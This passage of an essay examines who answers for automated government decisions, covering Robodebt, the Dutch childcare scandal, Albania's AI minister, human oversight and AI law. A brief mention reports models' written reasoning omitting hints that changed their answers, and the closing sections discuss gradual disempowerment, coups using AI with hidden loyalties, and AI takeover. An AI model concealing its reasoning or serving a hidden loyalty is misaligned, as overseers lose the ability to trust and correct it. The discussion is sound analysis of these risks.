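If a company biases its AI assistant the day before a vote, the people who find out will know whom to blame. Other decisions are harder to trace to anyone. A woman whose disability support has stopped may speak to a clerk who can only tell her what is on the screen, then to a manager who applies a policy he didn't write, and then to a software firm whose contract is with the council. Even if all of them are polite and well-meaning, she may never learn who decided to stop her support.

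### Rule by nobody

In *Economy and Society* (1922), the sociologist Max Weber described modern bureaucracy. Its officials have fixed duties and a superior, keep written files, and apply general rules "without regard for persons", so a nobleman and a labourer fill in the same form. Weber thought no other kind of administration was as fast, precise or predictable.

In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), Max Weber placed responsibility with politicians, giving them and officials different codes of honour. If a superior insists on an order that an official thinks is wrong, the official should carry it out as conscientiously as if he agreed with it. A politician must take personal responsibility for what he does and may not pass it on. This works only if the politician knows what his officials are doing, but Weber also described ministers as amateurs facing experts who guard their knowledge.

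In *On Violence* (1970), the political theorist Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody". Political thinkers had traditionally defined tyranny as government that doesn't have to account for itself, and she argued that by this definition bureaucracy is the most tyrannical government of all. A tyrant refuses to give an account, but his subjects know who he is and can petition, shame or overthrow him. In a fully developed bureaucracy, Arendt thought, people have no one to argue with or put pressure on.

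Arendt's ranking is wrong if we go by how much people suffer. Tyrants kill petitioners, while someone with a grievance against a tax office can usually hire a lawyer. Her argument works better as one about standing, because people can't demand reasons when there is nobody to ask. She also didn't accept rule by nobody as an excuse. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964), she wrote that when a defendant calls himself a cog in a machine, a court should ask why he became one and why he stayed.

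### Many hands and learning machines

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson observed that so many people contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say which of them is responsible for it. At the benefits office, councillors set the budget, a committee wrote the criteria, a firm trained the model, a manager told staff to clear forty files a day, and an official signed the refusal. Each can truthfully say that it would have happened without them, or that they couldn't have known about it.

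Thompson wanted to ask what each person did and what she could have found out. He rejected the easier options of blaming whoever is at the top, which is unfair if she had no way of knowing, and blaming everybody equally, which makes the worst offenders harder to identify. Examining each person's part takes time and access to records, which a claimant seldom has.

Computers give people more ways to avoid blame. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum pointed out that programmers treat bugs as inevitable, that officials blame the computer, and that software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them.

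In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that it is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she knows enough about it and has enough control over it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes its own behaviour, so neither its makers nor its operators can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that some of the harm such machines cause is nobody's fault.

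Matthias's argument is weakest in its claim about prediction. The makers of a benefits model can predict that it will wrongly refuse somebody, and can often estimate how many people it will wrongly refuse, even if they can't predict that it will refuse a particular woman in March. Similarly, a man who lets a bad-tempered dog loose in a park is responsible if it bites someone, even though he couldn't know whom it would bite. The argument is strongest for kinds of failure that nobody had reason to expect.

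When it is unclear who is responsible, people may also blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and the human operator of an automated system may similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the system and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light on the control panel led the operators to think the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close. Early accounts blamed the operators, who had acted on what the panel showed them.

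A 2018 crash in Arizona is less clear-cut. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The safety operator behind the wheel had been looking at her phone, and American investigators named her inattention as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for doing little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention when they watch a machine they almost never have to correct. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company. She could have braked, so she was partly to blame, but Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly.

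### Deciding in advance who answers

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that any responsibility gap will result from human choices. The law already holds people responsible for things they neither intended nor controlled. An employer pays for the damage a careless driver does on the job, and in many countries a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product even if nobody proves negligence. A legislature could likewise make the council answer for every decision its system makes.

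Responsibility could also fall on the wrong party. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that powerful technology companies are too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot risks. The committee wants responsibility to lie with those best able to prevent harm.

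Liability can get a victim compensated without making anyone answer for the harm. If an insurer sends the claimant a cheque, she has her money back, but nobody has had to face her or explain what happened. A law can require more than payment, for example by naming an official who must explain the system's decisions. Bermuda's government is trying something like this with a policy reported in bbc.bm's *Minister Lightbourne announces January review covering deepfakes, election material, personal likeness* (2026). Systems that review individual cases must have identified accountable officers, and a human must approve any final decision about a resident's rights, status or benefits.

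### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, whose faulty arithmetic featured in the discussion of explanations, shows how a government can have courts, tribunals and an ombudsman and still take years to answer. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the Department of Human Services developed the proposal, and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. Its purpose was to recover supposed overpayments going back to the financial year 2010–11. The automated part worked like this:

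1. A computer compared the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office with the fortnightly income that people had reported when they claimed benefits.
2. If the figures didn't match, the system sent the person a letter asking her to confirm or correct them online.
3. If she didn't reply, or couldn't find her old payslips, the system averaged her income over the year and calculated a debt.
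4. The government demanded the money, and could take it out of her tax refund or send private debt collectors.

Before the new system, officials asked employers for payroll records when the figures disagreed. They checked about 20,000 cases a year that way, and the new system could start that many in a week.

Officials, not the computer, chose to average people's income, although government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law didn't allow debts to be calculated this way. The government went ahead without changing the law.

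People who objected had to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from employers that had since closed. Some went to a tribunal. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaging couldn't establish a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people couldn't rely on Carney's ruling. The scheme stopped only in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato.

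Australia's Robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*. The royal commission reported in 2023. Its main finding, quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, was that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

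Holding individuals to account took longer still. The royal commission referred six officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reports that the commission declined because it expected little new evidence and had no power to punish anyone. The commission later reopened the matter and heard 39 witnesses, all in private. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an opinion piece, argues that the hearings should have been public. The Australian Public Service Commission found in 2024 that twelve current and former officials had broken its code of conduct a total of 97 times.

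### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and reclaims any overpayment. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to score applications for risk, and it sent the highest-scoring ones to officials for checking. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that the model's scores depended partly on whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that the officials received no information about why it had selected a file.

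Humans were therefore in the loop, since officials stopped the payments, asked for documents and decided what parents had to repay. They also read the law as all or nothing, so that a parent who couldn't prove she had paid the last few hundred euros of her own share might have to return a whole year's allowance. If they labelled her mistake as deliberate or grossly negligent, she couldn't repay in affordable instalments. In some cases the model played no part. In 2014, for example, officials stopped payments to more than 200 families because they suspected the families' childminding agency.

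Parents wrote letters, sent documents again and waited, in some cases for years. Those who went to court usually lost, because the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. The National Ombudsman had already criticised the treatment of the 2014 families in 2017. Tens of thousands of parents were affected, and some lost their homes.

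*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, blamed ministers and the tax authority. It also blamed parliament for passing a harsh law and the courts for upholding the harshest reading of it. The government resigned the next month. Two months later Mark Rutte won the election and remained prime minister. Resigning together was a real consequence, but it did little to establish who had done what, the question Thompson thought an inquiry should answer.

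### What automation added

Neither scandal depended on advanced AI. Robodebt's central calculation was simple division, and the worst decisions in the Dutch scandal were about law, made by people who could have made them with paper files.

Automation let the Australian government pursue people faster than any staff could have checked the claims, and it removed the step at which somebody might have noticed errors. An official who asked an employer for records would have seen that a fruit picker earned nothing in winter. In the Netherlands, the model flagged people as suspicious without giving a reason, and an official who doesn't know why a file is on her desk may treat the flag as evidence against the person.

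In one way, automation made Robodebt's errors easier to correct. Careless officials would have made different mistakes, and each claimant would have had to prove the one in her own case. Robodebt repeated the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times, so once the government conceded the mistake in one case, it couldn't defend the others.

Both governments were trying to catch cheats, so neither was much like Mill's good despot. A critic could say the cases show only that bad decisions are worse when nobody answers for them. But well-meaning officials also make mistakes, and they learn about many of them from complaints. If complaints reach no one with the power to act, officials may go on doing harm while believing they are helping.

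### Albania's AI minister

Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, has presented the lack of a human decision-maker as an advantage. In September 2025 he announced that an AI system called Diella would be the cabinet member in charge of public procurement. Officials who award contracts can take bribes or give in to threats, and Rama said Diella would do neither. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) quotes his promise of tenders "100 percent free from corruption".

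The people who build software and write its criteria can want money, even though the software can't. Prosecutors have since accused senior officials at the National Agency for the Information Society, which developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), Diella's own development was not among the tenders in question, and the investigation was still going on in August 2026. The accusations show why a losing bidder would want to know who controls the system, though they don't show that Diella is corrupt.

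Thirty-nine opposition MPs asked the Constitutional Court to annul parts of two presidential decrees, including one that made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The court refused on 8 October 2026 (Albanian Daily News, *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment*, 2026), so the decrees remain in force.

The court's reasons, published a month later, undermine the idea of an AI minister. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court described Diella as a data-processing platform with no legal personality and no ability to act independently. The public body or official to whom the law gave the power remains responsible for anything done through AI, and nobody may use the technology as an excuse to avoid that responsibility. *Kushtetuesja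 rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) records that two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

Diella also does much less than Rama first announced. In a speech published by the government's Media and Information Agency as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said that work on the new electronic procurement system was about to begin. Diella would help draft specifications and assess bids, but people would make the decisions. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that he also announced a second system, Gjoni, and promised that anyone with doubts could check the process by hand. A losing bidder should then have an official to challenge, if that official does more than approve Diella's recommendations.

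### When reviewers make things worse

The Albanian court also called for human oversight, as most laws and policies on automated decisions do. Whether oversight helps depends on how good the reviewers are.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 500 are wrong. Reviewers catch 20% of the wrong ones, which removes 100 errors. They also overturn 2% of the 9,500 right ones, which adds 190. That leaves 590 errors, 90 more than with no review.

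| Reviewers | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign everything | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Catch 20%, wrongly overturn 2% | 100 | 190 | 590 |
| Catch 20%, wrongly overturn 1% | 100 | 95 | 495 |
| Catch 60%, wrongly overturn 2% | 300 | 190 | 390 |

If a system's recommendations are right 95% of the time, reviewers who wrongly overturn 2% of the right ones must catch more than 38% of the wrong ones to reduce the total number of errors. This threshold rises as the system becomes more accurate. If the system were wrong in 2,000 of 10,000 cases, reviewers who caught 20% of the errors would remove 400 and add only 160.

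In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. The promise of oversight also makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, because a human is supposedly there to catch the errors. He proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works, and that the public should then be able to review and approve the plan.

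Later research mostly supports his doubts. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help where people had been better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI had been better.

American bail judges show the same problem outside the laboratory. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's advice on whether to release defendants before trial. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, so a court might gain by letting only those judges override the algorithm, though it would first have to identify them.

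Reviewers may also fail to correct unfairness. In an experiment by Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They followed a discriminatory system about as often as a fair one (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype. Civil servants who took part after the childcare scandal didn't show this pattern, perhaps because the scandal had made them more careful.

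### Someone to confront

The table shows only how many errors reviewers leave, and by that measure an official who signs everything does better than one who tries to review cases but does it badly. But a claimant may want a human who has to listen to her, give reasons and take the blame if those reasons are bad. A reviewer could do this without making the office any more accurate.

Reducing errors and giving claimants someone to confront require different people with different powers. To reduce errors, an office could give a small team time to test the system on sample cases and change it when they find a pattern of errors. To give claimants someone to confront, the office needs an official who meets those who complain, can see the whole file and can change the result. She would see only disputed cases, so she would have fewer chances to overturn correct decisions, but she would also miss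 claimants who don't know they could complain.

An official who can't change the result is little use for either job. In Australia, the government uses the Integrated Assessment Tool to decide how much home care older people receive. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026) reports that the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent research body, warned in November 2026 that the tool often underestimates what people need and that assessors are not allowed to correct it. An older woman can explain to an assessor why she can't manage the stairs, and the assessor can agree, but the result stays the same. The assessor is then in the position Elish described, because she is the one the woman will be angry with.

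### What the law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. This is narrower than a general right to a human decision, because it has exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, people can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

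Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation can avoid it by having a human sign off. The EU Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. The case concerned a woman who was refused a loan by a bank after SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-rating agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA maintained that the bank had made the decision, but the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Without the ruling, neither organisation would have had to give her the protection of Article 22.

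Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can understand a system's limits, stay alert to the temptation to rely on it too much, and ignore, override or stop it. Another article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the training and authority to do this. The Act does not require overseers to use their power to override well. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them, to 2 December 2027 for systems that assess eligibility for benefits.

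Britain has taken a different route, as Samiul Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK's version of the regulation has given people safeguards against significant decisions that are solely automated. They can get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. But these safeguards do not apply when a human is meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome. A claimant whose file an official really considers for ten minutes may therefore have fewer specific rights than one refused by a computer alone.

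She can still use ordinary appeals and ask a court to review the decision, because the public authority remains legally responsible. Samiul Huq thinks a 1976 House of Lords ruling about grammar schools in Tameside could help her. The Lords held that a minister must take reasonable steps to find out what he needs to know before he decides. Huq argues that an authority which relies heavily on an AI recommendation should therefore have to find out whether the system is suitable and reliable. That would make it harder to sign without asking questions. The test is lenient, though, since a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made.

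### Whether people should have a right to a human decision

The American law professor Aziz Huq doubts that the law should guarantee a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he finds most of the arguments for such a guarantee weaker than they look. Human decisions can also be inaccurate, biased and hard to explain, and handing a case to a person may not prevent the errors a machine would make, as the bail judges show. He suggests that people would do better with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", from a system that the state has properly tested and that respects due process, privacy and equality.

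This argument is strong for a claimant who mainly needs the right amount of money. A council that spent its budget on testing the system might help her more than one that spent it on reviewers who make things worse. But someone has to set the standard for a good machine decision, and someone has to answer when the system falls short, so the right Aziz Huq proposes also depends on people she can hold to account.

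Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend human judgement for a reason that doesn't depend on its accuracy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they argue that in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be liable to be judged. A juror who convicts a man of theft knows that she could one day be on trial herself, whereas a machine faces no such risk. The argument is more persuasive for juries than for benefits offices, where a well-paid official may never expect to need support. It is a reason to keep people in decisions that could send someone to prison, even if a tested system made fewer mistakes, but a much weaker reason to have an official add up a claimant's income.

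## Delegation that cannot be taken back

A council may be right to let a tested system add up claimants' incomes, but this is delegation only if the council can still take the work back. It could lose that ability without noticing, because it keeps the legal right to end the contract long after it has become unable to use that right.

### Why good agents are hard to dismiss

Principal-agent theory, which McCubbins used to explain when delegation goes wrong, treats delegation as a problem of control. A householder hires an electrician because she doesn't know how to wire a house, and for the same reason she can't tell whether he has done it well. In *The Governor's Dilemma* (2020), the political scientist Kenneth Abbott and his colleagues describe a trade-off between competence and control. A principal wants the most capable agent she can find. But the more his knowledge exceeds hers, the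 harder it is for her to monitor or overrule him, and he may eventually set the terms himself.

People who delegate work have ways to protect themselves. A householder who hires an electrician can pay for an inspection, hold back part of the fee until the lights work, or hire someone else next time. But she needs an independent inspector to check the work and a second electrician to replace the first.

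*Artificial Intelligence in Government*, by Alexander Wuttke, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr, examines how well principal-agent theory applies to AI systems. A human agent may shirk because he has his own interests. An AI system needn't have any, but its results can still differ from what officials want if the training data are biased or the officials defined the goal badly. The theory also assumes that the principal can offer the agent a take-it-or-leave-it contract. Governments often can't do this with AI, because outside companies supply the systems and set many of the terms.

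A council can't pressure a program by threatening to dismiss it, but it can pressure the company that sells it. If five companies offer benefits systems that can read the same files, the council can make them compete for its business. Better AI might make switching easier, since a new system could learn the old one's job from its records in days. The council would then have power over each supplier while depending on suppliers as a group. But if all five systems underestimate the same illness, switching between them won't help, and the council will need people who can assess a claim themselves.

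### How a town comes to depend on its system

Suppose the benefits office employs 40 officials at a cost of £1.6 million a year, and a system can do their work for £600,000. The council buys the system for five years and dismisses the officials. When the contract comes up for renewal, the supplier raises its price. To go back to officials, the council would have to find and train 40 people while the system kept running, at a one-off cost of, say, £3 million, and then pay £8 million in wages over the next five years. If no other company offers a system, the supplier can charge up to £2.2 million a year, £600,000 more than the officials used to cost, before the council would save money by leaving.

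The council has also lost what its officials knew. Some of it was never in the files, such as which clinic always sends its medical certificates late. Officials may lose their skills when software decides for them, but an institution can also lose knowledge when officials leave with their skills intact.

Governments have got into this position with much simpler technology. When unemployment claims surged in April 2020, New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, publicly asked for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959, because the state's claims system ran on it. New Jersey had been free to replace that system for decades, but it no longer employed enough people who understood it.

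The British Post Office had a stronger reason to leave its supplier. Courts had convicted hundreds of people who ran local post offices of theft, fraud or false accounting, relying on figures from Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu built. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create shortfalls that didn't exist. By 2025 hardly anyone in Britain would have defended the arrangement, but the Post Office was still using Horizon and paying Fujitsu to support it because the replacement was late and over budget.

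This can happen without anyone choosing to give up control. It is sensible to buy a system that works and to dismiss officials who have nothing to do. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* calls the pattern "failure by success", because early gains hide how much harder it is becoming to turn back. A council could protect itself by keeping eight of its officials to decide a share of the claims and train others if necessary. They would cost £320,000 a year, about a third of what the system saves. When the system is working well, that spending will look like waste, and a proposal to cut it will probably succeed.

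### What happens when people notice

The same paper reports an experiment on how people react to this kind of dependence. The researchers analysed answers from 1,198 people in Britain, recruited from an online panel. Each person read three short descriptions of a government at work, covering tax returns, welfare claims and the risk assessments that courts use in bail decisions. For each description, participants were randomly assigned one of five versions. In one, officials did the work, slowly and with some mistakes. In another, an AI system did it faster and more cheaply. The other three described the same benefits but added a problem: the state had come to depend on the AI, people could hardly challenge its decisions, or nobody could tell how it reached them.

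The dependency text for taxes described a government that had dismissed many of its auditors. When the AI then made systematic errors on self-employed people's returns, nobody left had the expertise to find the cause. Experts in the text warned that returning to human auditing would hardly be possible.

Reading only about AI's benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. It also raised people's sense, measured on a scale from 1 to 7, that they were losing control over important decisions.

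| What people read | Average sense of lost control |
|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | about 4.50 |
| The same, but the state depends on the AI | 5.43 |
| The same, but people can hardly challenge it | 5.36 |
| The same, but nobody can see how it decides | 5.43 |

So people can trust a government more while feeling less in control of it, which is roughly how the subjects of a good despot might feel. But in all three versions that added a problem, trust fell below the level for human officials, and between 66% and 71% of their readers wanted the state to use less AI.

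The experiment measured how people felt about a state they had only read about. It couldn't measure whether anyone had lost control, and people might react differently to a real tax office that paid their refunds on time. The panel also wasn't a random sample of the British public.

A more serious problem is that the researchers named these risks only for AI. The text about officials mentioned delays and errors, but not that a tax office might depend on a few experts close to retirement, or that an official might refuse to explain his decisions. The dependency text described the state as "at the mercy of the AI system", so it would be surprising if its readers had felt in control. Some of the rise from 4.14 to 5.43 may therefore be a reaction to a badly run office rather than to AI. Testing a version in which a government depended on a human consultancy it couldn't replace would show how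 much of the effect is due to AI.

Even so, the results suggest that voters would object to dependence if they knew about it. But they may find out too late. A council that has just bought a system has mostly benefits to report, and by the time voters read about unexplained errors, the people who could have fixed them may have left.

### What the law asks of delegated power

Legislatures have long delegated power to people who know more than they do, and courts have developed rules for it. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on the American rules. Congress creates expert agencies to regulate medicines or power stations, and neither members of Congress nor the judges who review the agencies' decisions can match the agencies' expertise. Agencies can also drift from their purpose, for example by growing too close to the industry they regulate.

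American law limits the powers Congress may delegate. Since a 1928 case about tariffs, Congress has had to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, though judges have accepted some very vague ones. On questions of great economic or political importance, the Supreme Court now also expects Congress to say explicitly that it is delegating the decision.

Other rules concern how an agency decides. It must usually publish a proposed regulation and consider the public's comments. It must also give its real reasons, and they must fit the evidence. In 1983 the Court rejected the government's decision to scrap a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because the agency hadn't explained why it didn't simply require airbags. The judges could notice this gap without knowing how to design a car. In 2019 the Court stopped the government from adding a citizenship question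 to the census because the official reason appeared contrived.

Caputo thinks much of this could carry over to AI, and his main concern is the use of AI systems to help govern AI itself. A company might let a system propose how capable a new model must be before it needs a full safety evaluation. It would give the system clear guidance and a set process to follow, and a person who answers for the result would accept or reject the proposal. He suggests that people might largely decide some matters themselves, such as the military use of autonomous AI. A council could take the same approach to benefits, letting a system propose how to score medical evidence while councillors decide how much support a disabled person should get.

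The requirement to give real reasons is harder to transfer. Caputo hopes researchers will learn to inspect AI systems well enough that people can know more about a system's reasons than about an agency's. That may happen, but when Anthropic tested two models in 2025, the models' written reasoning usually left out a hint that had changed their answers. Public comment is also a problem because machines can write comments. When an American regulator asked for views on internet rules in 2017, it received over 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found nearly 18 million were fake. Language models have since made fakes cheaper to produce and more varied.

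Even without automation, the US Congress can give power away more easily than it can take it back. Under a 1983 ruling, it can cancel an agency's decision only by passing a new law, which the president may veto. Congress created the president's national emergency power by an ordinary vote. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Donald Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

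A legislature can avoid giving up a power permanently by writing an expiry date into the law, so that the power returns to it unless it votes for renewal. A town council could set a similar expiry date for its automated benefits system. But councillors with 10,000 claims waiting and no caseworkers will renew the system, whatever they think of it, because the legal right to take the work back doesn't give them anyone to do it.

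### What a state needs from its people

So far the council has been the principal, and the people of the town its principal in turn. They can vote it out if it won't act. A government that stopped needing its people, though, might also stop listening to them. This is the worry behind gradual disempowerment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the best-known case for it. Applied to states, their argument runs like this:

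1. Governments serve their people fairly well, partly because people vote and protest, and partly because governments need them to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight.
2. If AI does most of this work better and more cheaply, governments that compete with one another will have strong reasons to use it.
3. Governments will then need people less, so ignoring them will cost less.
4. Votes and protests will also lose force, because much of their force came from what people could refuse to do.
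5. People may then be unable to change course, even if they want to and the law allows it.

Some historical evidence supports the first step. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers gave their subjects a larger say because the rulers needed their money and sons for war. Kulveit and colleagues add that states had reason to pay for schools when they needed educated workers. They think this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments responsive, and that people overlook it because no state has ever been without it.

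A general strike shows how the third step works. Suppose a state collects 100 units of revenue a year, 80 of which depend on people turning up for work. Workers threaten to stop for a year unless the government gives every benefits claimant the right to a hearing before a human tribunal, which would cost 30 units. If the state refuses, it loses 80, so it does better to give in. If it got most of its revenue from machines, and a strike by equally angry and well-organised workers would stop only 10 units, it would save 20 by refusing.

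| Revenue a strike would stop | Gain to the government from conceding |
|---|---|
| 80 | 50 |
| 50 | 20 |
| 35 | 5 |
| 25 | −5 |
| 10 | −20 |

The workers' bargaining power falls steadily down the table, but the government's choice changes only once, when the revenue at risk drops below 30. Until then, citizens may see no difference in how the government treats them. They could go on winning every dispute for years while losing more than half their bargaining power.

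Real governments also care about votes, their reputation and sometimes justice, none of which is in the table. People can also withhold obedience, not just revenue. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government, and the local authorities held back the thousands of police and soldiers who were ready to stop them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a dictator has to worry about whether his forces will obey, and that automated surveillance and weapons could remove this worry. These technologies could also let a government break up a protest before it grew large enough to make anyone hesitate.

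In the milder version of the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues, life under such a state might be good. Crime and petty corruption would fall and public services would improve. Politicians would rely on AI to work out which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant. The state would then look much like Mill's good despotism, though it would still hold elections. In the harsher version, people would struggle to get food, land and energy that machines could use more profitably, and Kulveit and colleagues think this could even end in human extinction.

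The state could replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this would keep people fed but warn that it might weaken them politically. People would lose the leverage they have as taxpayers and depend on a payment the government could withdraw. The risk would depend heavily on whether the payment came from the annual budget or from a fund that citizens owned and ministers couldn't control.

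Keeping AI systems obedient wouldn't solve the problem either. Each system could do exactly what its owner asked while the owners, competing with one another, gradually stopped needing anybody else. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this.

### Power that a few people take

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes a faster danger. Seizing a country by force has always required many helpers, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. With advanced AI, a few people might not need them. A president could fill the army and civil service with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into models that the government later buys. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup or design weapons.

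Like Kulveit's, this argument starts from the idea that people protect themselves by being able to refuse. But a coup is intentional, and somebody gains the power that everyone else loses. Under gradual disempowerment, the president might end up with as little real influence as his voters.

AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment also call for different precautions. To prevent coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to refuse to help with them, independent experts to check models for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the strongest systems so that none has a monopoly. Sharing access could make gradual disempowerment worse, because more organisations would compete to replace people with AI. Having fewer competitors would ease that pressure, but each would be better placed to seize power.

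Writers who worry about concentrated power also disagree about whose power to fear most. The historian Jill Lepore emphasises private companies. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026), she defines the artificial state as "the rule of humans by machines manufactured by corporations" (quoted in Szalai, 2026). In an interview with NSPR (*Author Jill Lepore discusses new book*, 2026), she describes a successor to liberal democracy in which corporations own and control public discourse. She doesn't think this has fully happened yet. She calls the belief that it is inevitable a "bogus premise" (Tech Times UK, *AI Could Leave Humans With Less Control*, 2026).

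Arab News reports that *AI and Political Freedom*, by Matthew Botvinick, an expert on AI and democratic theory, treats AI as a useful tool for leaders with authoritarian aims. Botvinick also thinks there are ways to protect political freedom.

Private and political power are hard to separate when a government runs its offices on a company's models. The government depends on the company, which needs the government's contracts and permits. Only the government can pass laws and send in the police, so it is the stronger party as long as it is willing to use these powers and can manage without the company's product for a while.

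The White House accord on highly advanced AI, signed on 29 September 2026, is an example of a government making little use of that advantage. Trump signed it with the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor may well find problems that a company missed, but a company that ignores its auditor breaks no law, so the accord falls short of accountability in Bovens's sense. It is still far from abdication, since Congress could replace the accord with a statute if it could agree on one.

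### Whether people would really lose their leverage

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) points out that powerful AI doesn't automatically make people powerless, because having the power to do things is different from having power over others. A researcher who cures cancer and gets rich can do more than before, and so can her patients. Anyone who argues that AI would disempower people therefore has to explain how an increase in AI's power would reduce theirs.

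Bales separates three possible losses. AI systems might use illegitimate power to control people. People might become unable to build decent lives for themselves, or humanity might lose its influence over where civilisation goes, even if daily life remained pleasant. As an example of the third loss, he imagines people flourishing on Earth while AI systems run the rest of the galaxy without consulting them.

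Bales finds that the radical forms of these losses depend on strong assumptions. A system whose only goal is to give good advice on one share purchase in the next minute has no reason to take over the world, so the danger comes mainly from systems with vast, open-ended goals. To have a motive for controlling people, a system would have to be strong enough to overpower them but weak enough to benefit from their labour or be threatened by their resistance. Force would also have to serve its goals better than trade, although countries often get what they want from each other more easily by trading. He considers the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative.

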